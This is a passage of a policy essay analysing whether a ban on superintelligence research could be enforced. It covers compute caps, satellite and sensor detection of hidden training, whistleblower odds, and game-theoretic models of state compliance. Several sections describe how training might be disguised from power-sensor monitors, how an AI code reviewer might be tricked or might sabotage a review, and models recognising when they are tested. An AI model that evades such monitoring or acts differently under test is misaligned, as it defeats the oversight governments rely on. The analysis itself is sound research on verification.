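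Twenty megawatts can power roughly 14,000 H100s and their cooling. At 40% of top speed, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in two days. The power limit alone would therefore allow many training runs that the draft treaty forbids. The words "at scale" could bring smaller sites under the moratorium, but the bill does not define the phrase.

Congress would have to pass further laws before construction could resume. These would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the industry's wealth, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate. Local communities would also get to approve or reject new sites. In the meantime, the energy secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites.

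The bill would also prohibit the export of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so American companies would lose most of their foreign market for AI chips. The export ban would keep developers from moving their data centres abroad, at least until other countries could make enough chips of their own.

A moratorium like this would slow the growth of compute without restricting what scientists may study. It would not stop progress toward superintelligence, since developers could keep improving algorithms and use existing data centres for training runs of any size. The conditions for ending it mostly concern jobs, prices and the environment, and Congress could meet them before anyone knows how to control superintelligence. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Both it and Sanders's later bill to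 ban superintelligence will lapse with the current Congress unless they pass.

### The surveillance objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a fuller defence of More's warning about authoritarian control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from common materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people among billions would, and governments could prevent disaster only by stopping all of them.

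Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might be needed, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while software checks the recordings and alerts officials to anything suspicious. He recognises that a tyrant could use such a system. He argues that if technological development continues, civilisation will probably need much stronger policing and global governance at some point to survive.

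Whether this applies to superintelligence depends on the resources the smallest dangerous project needs. If it needs thousands of specialised chips, governments have to watch data centres and the companies that supply them. If it needs sixteen, they also have to watch universities and small businesses. The problem resembles Bostrom's kitchen bomb only if a home computer is enough, but it moves closer to that case as training methods become more efficient.

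Defenders of a long ban reply that outlawing frontier research would slow the arrival of such methods. People have abandoned or greatly slowed other lines of research for decades without a police state. This evidence supports a ban of about fifty years much better than one of a thousand. But a police state might not last a thousand years either, since each new generation of officials would have to be persuaded to maintain it.

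Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with powers to track chips and researchers, and they accept that governments could abuse those powers. They point out that the United States already controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that continuing to develop superintelligence is a greater danger to freedom, because if a company built and controlled it, one to ten people might gain unrivalled power.

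That comparison is persuasive only if someone would otherwise build superintelligence and manage to control it, and it doesn't make the monitoring less intrusive. A better defence is to limit monitoring to large concentrations of chips and the small number of people able to do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people. Monitoring them would be a serious intrusion, but a much smaller one than putting a camera on everyone.

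### How much time restrictions could buy

Governments could slow the growth of compute considerably by capping chip production, without dismantling anything. Suppose the world has 45 million H100-equivalents and its factories produce another 30 million a year, roughly what estimates for 2026 imply. If production keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will be ten times larger in a little over two years. If governments instead cap production at 30 million H100-equivalents a year, so that better chips use up more of the quota, the tenfold increase would take about 13 years. Halving production would extend this to 27 years. Growth would be slower still because old chips wear out, which these figures ignore.

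Capping the production of AI chips is a better option than freezing the manufacturing processes in leading-edge factories. A cap would let people keep the AI services they already have. Its main drawbacks would be more expensive compute, slower improvement in those services, and large losses for investors who have bet on rapid growth. A freeze would delay AI progress further, but it would also affect every phone and laptop, and companies could offset part of the delay with better chip packaging.

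Slowing robotics in general would be very expensive. A government could instead require permission for fully automated chip factories, which would address the most worrying use of robots while leaving car factories and warehouses alone. This would cost little now because no such factories exist. Ordinary science cannot be restricted as narrowly. Governments can forbid a few recognised kinds of AI research, but they could not restrict everything that might turn out to be useful to it without giving up most of the benefits of science.

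The third premise therefore holds for technology as a whole but not for the chips that matter most for AI. But if the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands agreed to a cap without China, Huawei could keep producing chips. In theory, the chips it will make in 2026 could together perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 40% of their top speed, enough to match the training compute of some of the largest models so far. Such a cap would slow the world's AI industry but could not contain a determined Chinese project, and it would weaken further once Chinese factories could make the memory and lithography machines they now lack.

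## Whether forbidden research could be detected

The fourth premise of the case against a ban is that violations would go undetected. How likely that is depends on the kind of violation. Training a large model requires a building full of chips and the electricity to run them. Testing a new training method may require only a few machines, which leave almost no physical trace. A person who only thinks about new methods needs no chips, but their colleagues, notes or employer may reveal the work. An AI system doing the same thinking would still need chips to run on.

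### Large training runs

Frontier AI companies train their models in conspicuous buildings. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres using satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how such sites are built. Its analysts recognise them by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. The largest by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and draws 946 megawatts, nearly enough electricity for a city the size of San Diego.

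A forbidden project could use a small data centre, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes as harder to detect than a large one. Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The paper cites a program for classifying satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

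The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's cap, and 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs so far. The times assume H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
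| 10,000 | Unusual cooling plant for the building's size | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Satellites could easily miss a site with 1,000 H100s, and such a site could exceed the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month. At first this would matter little, because a run of that size is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1. Reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 8,000 H100s, which is close to the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about 900 H100s could achieve the same result two years later.

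Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly visit them all. But a site with 100 H100s draws about as much as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of such customers.

Investigators could also use sales records to find chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips matched the H100, one per cent of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. But if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to find the old stock only once, and old chips eventually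 wear out.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be hard to hide. But their figure for what satellites can find is based on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

### What known data centres are doing

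The draft treaty lets people keep using existing AI models, so most chips would stay switched on, and inspectors would need to know whether the chips were running those models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous access to the sites, along with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors still could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn those chips off. The treaty would also allow limits on the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow cables can make large-scale training impractical.

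*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the options for overseeing thousands of chips over several months. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, it described six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these with little preparation. The other three are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified with these three technologies, but expected that violators could get around the technologies until engineers had done much more work.

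Since then, sensors have advanced further than network monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper on network monitoring, offers only a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's traffic in a way both sides can trust. For sensors, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) cited software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but could cite no systematic test against operators who did not. Two later experiments began to provide such tests.

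For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished between training models, running them and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. An ordinary electricity meter could not do this, because a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training. The probe took ten million readings a second, enough to show the distinctive rhythm of training.

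Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. They tested the software on each disguise after preparing it with only the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the hardest. An additional rule raised the lowest figure to 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a violator would need more time or more chips.

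Inspectors cannot anticipate every way of hiding forbidden work, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave his monitoring software only examples of permitted work and had it flag everything else. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording is corrupt, the software can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

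One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very few for a single chip, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips triggered alarms together, as they probably would during a large training run. However, Kimpson tested only one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusted a disguise in response to it. Both experiments make sensor-based verification more credible than it was in 2025, but neither comes close to a trial in a working data centre.

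### Small experiments

The main evidence on how much compute new ideas require is a study that Scher cites, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). It lists 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in the main stage of training. For each one, Barnett estimated how much computation the experiments in the paper that introduced it took and, where the paper gave enough information, recorded the capacity of the hardware.

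Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations, and about half needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Their published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in little more than a day. By Barnett's figures, the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would have been enough for about two-thirds of the innovations whose hardware is known.

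Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, so the fourth premise is largely right for small experiments. Barnett likewise concludes that limiting compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's figures leave out much of the work, though. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and researchers at other companies often have to repeat a successful one at a larger scale before anyone trusts it. He also had no access to the methods of companies that keep their research secret, and he did not study the later stages of training. These omissions make forbidden research look easier to hide than it is. But researchers short of compute would probably waste less of it, and might look for ideas that need less compute to test.

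Developing new ideas is also taking more computation. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity used roughly doubled each year. Barnett calculates that if these trends continued to 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cap that would have blocked few ideas in 2017 could then block many. The trend may partly reflect what companies could afford rather than what the research required, so it is weak evidence of how much computation people would need under a ban.

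Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting forbidden research when it was tested at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable innovations since 2017 depended strongly on scale. A secret group with eight chips could therefore come up with a promising method without knowing whether it would work in a frontier model, and would need a large cluster to find out. If inspectors monitored nearly all large clusters, they could examine the training code there for methods that nobody had used when the ban began. Scher considers this check especially valuable. It could keep the group's result from being useful, although it would not find the original experiment.

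This check would not catch groups that had a large hidden cluster or used methods efficient enough not to need one. Scher also suggests testing new AI models for unexplained improvements, which could reveal a violation. The results could only prompt an investigation, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a model should be, and some models now recognise when they are being tested.

### The people who could do it

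Frontier research takes rare skills, so the people who can do it are easier to monitor than small computing clusters. The number of people to monitor depends on who is counted. According to Scher, the technical staff of the frontier AI companies number in the thousands, but including every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company would bring the total to tens of millions. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

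A ban would discourage most of these people without any inspections. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, assuming that researchers would fear prison and disgrace and that investors would withdraw their money. He calls the figure informal and speculative, and notes that it depends on how credible enforcement is, so it can't be used as evidence that a ban would be enforceable. If people thought they would never be caught, effort might fall much less.

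It also matters who continues the research. If 20,000 people do frontier research today, a fall to between 1% and 10% of the current level would leave the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 researchers. They might achieve little if they were scattered across the world in small groups. But a government could employ the same number in a single secret laboratory, where they would have little reason to fear that it would prosecute them.

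Scher considers three kinds of violator. The most dangerous is a state with excellent security and perhaps a secret data centre. Inspectors may not know its project exists. The second is established AI developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which have the most expertise, but the authorities know about them and they generally obey the law. The third is academics and other researchers with few resources, some of them motivated by ideology. Scher expects this group to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a new approach to AI.

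He lists 28 mechanisms for dealing with these violators and divides them into four groups according to what they target:

- **Covert projects (eight mechanisms):** whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations, among others.
- **Declared high-risk organisations (twelve):** automated review of code, resident auditors, advance approval of research plans and checks on chip design, among others.
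- **Declared chips (five):** reviews of training methods and data, and checks on what AI models are being asked to do, among others.
- **Non-proliferation (three):** keeping algorithms, training data and AI models capable of research out of the wrong hands, and preventing developers from building such models at all.

Scher informally ranks the mechanisms within each group by their costs and benefits. For detecting covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second. Governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. He suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme as a model. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

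The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on the size of the project. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. If these chances are independent, a project with *n* members has a yearly chance of exposure of

1 − 0.99^n.

That gives 63% for 100 people but only about 10% for ten. The real chances are not independent, since a government can choose people it trusts and keep most of them ignorant of the project's purpose. Baker and colleagues are similarly uncertain how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are.

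Scher's first choice for monitoring known companies is automated code review. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. This would protect trade secrets better than having foreign officials read everything, and it could cover far more material. But inspectors would have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code, that nobody had tricked the AI system, and that the system was not sabotaging the review.

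Reviewers would also face the problem of defining what the ban covers. It is fairly easy to check a rule against all new training with sensors, which need to distinguish training a model from running one. But to enforce a rule against research that "advances general AI", someone has to understand the purpose of an experiment, which no current sensor can measure.

### When AI systems do the research

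These methods work best while forbidden research needs both experts and compute. Scher points out that once AI systems can do all the research, compute will be the only thing left to detect. AI systems don't resign, attend conferences or confide in friends, so investigators would lose those ways of finding a project. If five people and a large number of AI agents could replace the team of 100 in the example above, the yearly chance of exposure would fall from 63% to about 5%.

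Automation also makes known data centres harder to check. Kimpson's monitor flags training because training differs physically from running a finished model. But an AI system designing a better training method is a finished model being run, and a power sensor cannot distinguish this from the same system writing an office report. Inspectors would have to see the model's inputs and outputs. AI companies already screen requests for prohibited uses such as making biological weapons, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a rival government that the screening covered every request would be much harder.

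Such screening would also have to cover nearly every relevant cluster, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. AI systems running on a few unmonitored machines could do research around the clock, though they would still need chips for experiments and eventually a large cluster to test their best ideas.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this kind of monitoring was less urgent, because existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance superintelligence on their own. That reasoning is less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents do so much research.

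One response is to prevent developers from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. These limits would not affect models that companies have already trained. For those, governments could permit chips to run only approved models and guard the weights of unapproved ones. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state, which would need to steal the weights only once.

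Automation helps inspectors in some ways. They could use AI to review more code than human auditors could. Monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so a government could record everything a research agent did without reading anyone's private messages. These advantages apply only to chips inspectors know about. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and automation makes them more valuable to a violator.

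### How long inspectors have

To contain a secret project, inspectors have to find it early enough for governments to stop it before it succeeds. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each year, they have a 19% chance of catching a project that needs two years and a 65% chance of catching one that needs ten. Restrictions that slow research therefore make detection more likely, even if they do not make the research more visible. A secret project that obtains a large, capable model is harder to detect, because it can be smaller and finish sooner.

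Present evidence suggests that forbidden research would be easiest to detect in a project that resembles a frontier AI company, with tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of experts. A few researchers with eight chips could probably escape notice, but they would be unlikely to get near superintelligence unless they discovered a method that needed far less computing power or obtained an AI system that could do most of the research. The hardest case is a government with a few thousand hidden chips, a small trusted staff and a model good enough to replace the experts it did not recruit.

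## Whether companies and rival states would comply

The fifth premise of the case against a ban is that rivals gain too much from superintelligence, or the steps toward it, to comply. This is much less plausible for companies than for countries, because a company that defies its government can lose its funding, staff and buildings. A country that breaks a treaty faces only the penalties that other governments are able and willing to impose.

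### Companies

Frontier AI developers would find it hard to break a ban in the country where they work. They spend billions of dollars of other people's money, employ thousands of people who could resign or inform on them, and train their models at sites visible in satellite images. The American and British bills would add prison terms and heavy corporate penalties.

The US government has shown that it can quickly make an AI company obey. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, so it had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way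 to bypass Fable's safeguards. It complied, though it objected that they had offered only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Officials had often used such letters to control chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

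In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access to both models. In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to go public and had good reason to avoid a long fight. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company withdrew it within hours of being legally ordered to.

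This is strong evidence that the US government can take a domestic developer's product off the market, but very weak evidence about secret research. The order controlled who could use two finished models. Anthropic kept the models and its chips, and the order did not forbid it to train new models. Any customer could also see that Fable had stopped working, which would not be possible with a halted training run. And the government was trying to keep a powerful tool from foreigners, not to slow AI down.

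Some companies might welcome a law that also restrained their competitors. On 12 September Amodei, who in January had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the fears overblown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, according to a speech by Lord Hunt of Kings Heath recorded in Hansard (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and nobody has yet tested them. But they suggest that companies keep pushing ahead largely because they fear being overtaken, and a law that binds every company removes much of that fear within one country.

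A company could break a ban much more easily if its own government helped. Officials could protect it from prosecution, pay for its chips and keep inspectors away. The harder question is therefore whether governments would comply.

### When a secret project pays

A simple model shows what might deter a government. Let *d* be the chance that others detect a covert project in time to stop it, and *q* the chance that the government keeps control of the superintelligence if it builds one. *B* is its gain if it keeps control, *L* its loss if it doesn't, and *P* the penalty if others catch it. Compared with complying, the project pays if

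(1 − d)[qB − (1 − q)L] − dP > 0.

The expression in square brackets is the value of a project that nobody stops. Suppose B is 100 and L is 300, in arbitrary units. A leader who estimates q at 0.7 values the project at 70 − 90 = −20 and has no reason to start it, even if nobody could detect it. If the leader estimates q at 0.9, the value is 90 − 30 = 60, and with a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 60 to deter the project. The table gives the penalty needed in other cases.

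| Chance of keeping control (q) | Value if nobody stops it | Penalty needed if d = 0.1 | Penalty needed if d = 0.5 | Penalty needed if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −20 | None | None | None |
| 0.8 | 20 | 180 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 540 | 60 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 720 | 80 | 9 |

Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary penalty by a factor of nine, which is why companies are easier to deter. If a well-known developer has a 90% chance of being caught, a small penalty is enough. A government with a few thousand hidden chips and a small, loyal staff might have a 10% chance, and few punishments short of war would inflict a loss more than five times as large as the gain it hoped for.

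In the model, whether a government complies depends on what its leaders believe, and they can be wrong about q. Among governments with the same evidence, the most overconfident is the most likely to cheat.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that this should be enough to persuade governments to stop. In the model, a 10% chance of losing control deters an undetectable project only if the loss is more than nine times the gain. Most people would surely consider extinction a loss that large. But a leader might expect something milder than extinction, or not believe the experts.

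Safety research could also weaken deterrence. Scher and colleagues want researchers to use the halt to learn how to control superintelligence. If the research goes well, q rises, and a secret project becomes more attractive while the halt is still in force. In Gan's model of a treaty, joint safety research had the opposite effect, because it made cooperation more valuable. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

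### If a government expects its rival to cheat

The calculation so far assumes that a government loses nothing by complying. If it expects its rival to cheat, complying carries a loss too. Call this loss *A*. Cheating now pays if

(1 − d)[qB − (1 − q)L] − dP > −A.

Suppose that the government would lose 100 if the rival controlled its superintelligence and 300 if nobody did. If the rival has a 90% chance of keeping control and a 50% chance of being caught in time, the expected loss from its project, A, is 0.5 × (90 + 30) = 60. The penalty needed to deter the government's own project rises from 60 to 180. If q, the chance of keeping control, is 0.7 for both countries, A is 80. A government that would not have cheated even without a penalty would then be deterred only by a penalty of more than 140.

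These figures exaggerate the temptation to start a project because they assume that doing so removes the danger from the rival's project. Inspectors might stop the government's own project, or the rival might finish first. Suppose that each project has an independent 50% chance of being caught, and that each is equally likely to win if both survive. The penalties needed then fall to 75 when q is 0.9 and 25 when q is 0.7. Suspicion still makes a ban harder to maintain, but by much less than the simple comparison suggests.

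A suspicious government can also demand an inspection or publish its evidence, which makes it more likely that someone will stop the rival's project. Scher and colleagues recognise that this may not be enough, and expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

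People who think a ban is hopeless often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that AI need not be like this. She compared the competitors to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints for the riches may break the ice and drown along with everyone else, so running can be a mistake even for a selfish person.

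The model shows when each side is right. The table gives one government's payoffs if nobody can detect cheating and there are no penalties. If both countries cheat, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Chance of keeping control | Both comply | Only this government cheats | Only the rival cheats | Both cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 60 | −120 | −30 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −20 | −160 | −90 |
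| 0.7 alone, 0.4 in a race | 0 | −20 | −160 | −180 |

If both governments expect a 90% chance of keeping control of superhuman AI, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating gains 60 against a rival that complies and reduces the loss from 120 to 30 against one that cheats. At 70%, a government does best by doing whatever its rival does. Both would prefer to comply, but only if each trusts the other to do the same. Inspections would then serve mainly to reassure each side, and even weak penalties may be enough.

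The bottom row of the table is based on the assumption that racing makes an accident more likely. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*. If the AI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If it isn't, everyone gets 0, so when *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

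Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams, or equivalently if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the winning AI has only a 30% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity doubles that chance to 60%.

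Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can increase with extra teams, and that it grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Inspectors who told each country exactly how close its rival was to building the AI could therefore make a race more dangerous if the treaty later collapsed and one began. The model leaves out the option a ban is meant to protect, which is that nobody builds the AI.

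With that option restored, suppose a race would cut the chance of keeping control from 70% to 40%, as in the bottom row. The government is then better off complying even if it is certain its rival is cheating, because joining the race would raise its expected loss from 160 to 180. This is the situation Grace compares to thin ice. Her argument is correct if racing is dangerous enough, but it deters only leaders who believe it is. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will see a prisoner's dilemma, or simply a prize to be won.

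### Sanctions and threatened disruption

If states face a prisoner's dilemma, the ban has to rely on outside pressure. Besides the draft treaty's sanctions, Scher and colleagues propose rewards for joining, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country caught cheating could lose those rewards, which would increase the penalty without anyone having to attack the country.

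Sanctions would work best against countries that import their chips, because cutting off the supply both punishes the country and slows its project. They would work less well between the United States and China, because a break in trade would hurt both heavily. Sanctions also take time to hurt, and a government close to superintelligence might endure them for the few months it still needed. If its project succeeded, other countries might no longer be able to punish it.

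*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes getting around this last problem with a broad public agreement that cheats should lose more than they gain. A future superintelligence would learn about the agreement in training and might enforce it against its own makers. In the model, this would reduce B even if nobody detected the project. But a cheating government would presumably try to build a system that obeyed it and ignored such agreements. Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for commitments would be too untrustworthy to be worth building. That may be true, but a government confident enough to cheat might not be persuaded.

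Governments could also threaten to disrupt a forbidden project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers already deter one another in this way, because each can sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. The methods could range from cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. The draft treaty would also permit disruption.

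The threat is credible only if carrying it out would be better than waiting. Suppose a government has the payoffs above with q at 0.9, so that it would lose 120 on average if a rival finished its project. Suppose also that attacking has an expected loss of 50, including the risk of war. If the government is 30% sure that a rival has such a project and will finish it unless attacked, its expected loss from waiting is 36, so it should wait. At 60% certainty, that loss is 72, so it should attack. Better intelligence therefore makes the threat more credible and an attack on an innocent data centre less likely.

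Escalation is a serious risk because the countries most able to build superintelligence also have nuclear weapons. A government that loses a data centre may retaliate, especially if the site also served its hospitals or armed forces. If it expects an attack, it may move its project underground, where it is harder to detect. If warning times are short, both sides have a reason to act before they are sure. Threatening disruption works better against a small country or a private group than against a major power, but the case against a ban mostly concerns major powers.

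### What governments said in late 2026

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit the development of superintelligence. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle its growth. Trump had already called the existential threat a hoax, according to Roytburg. At the UN in 2025, a senior White House official had also rejected global governance of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

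Others at the UN wanted more control, though none of their proposals amounted to a ban. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, describes a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. Leaders, mostly European, had urged binding safety measures, but Roytburg reports that the United States and China withheld their support. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also called for leading countries to share information about new risks. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate, agree on common tests for AI models and disclose incidents more fully.

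A UN scientific panel warned in a new report of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). A leader who considers only how unlikely the harm is has little reason to give up a large gain. If the chance of losing control is 1%, the loss would have to be more than 99 times the gain to deter a leader from pursuing an undetectable project.

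Four days after Trump's UN speech, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, a name that makes them sound closer to a treaty than they are. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and the Chinese text, also quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them an AI dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

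In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the next summit, in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety while Trump again opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Meanwhile, new American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

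An incident channel could make it less likely that one country mistakes an accident for cheating. It wouldn't let either country inspect the other's data centres, so it would barely change the chance of detecting a secret project. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, and the channel would fit an early stage. But Xi's support for coordination is weak evidence that China would accept a ban, because the safety and human control he has called for are compatible with continuing to develop more capable AI.

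### The charge of unilateral disarmament

Many opponents of a ban say it would amount to unilateral disarmament, much as Max More did in his reply to Bill Joy in 2000. Trump similarly opposes new guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. The charge has some force against a law that binds only one country, since Scher and colleagues expect the American lead to last about six months if the United States pauses alone.

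Calling a pause "disarmament" is an exaggeration, because a paused country would still have its chips, its models and most of its experts, and could start again. But if the United States paused with a six-month lead and resumed as soon as that lead was gone, it would have given up its whole lead for only six months of delay.

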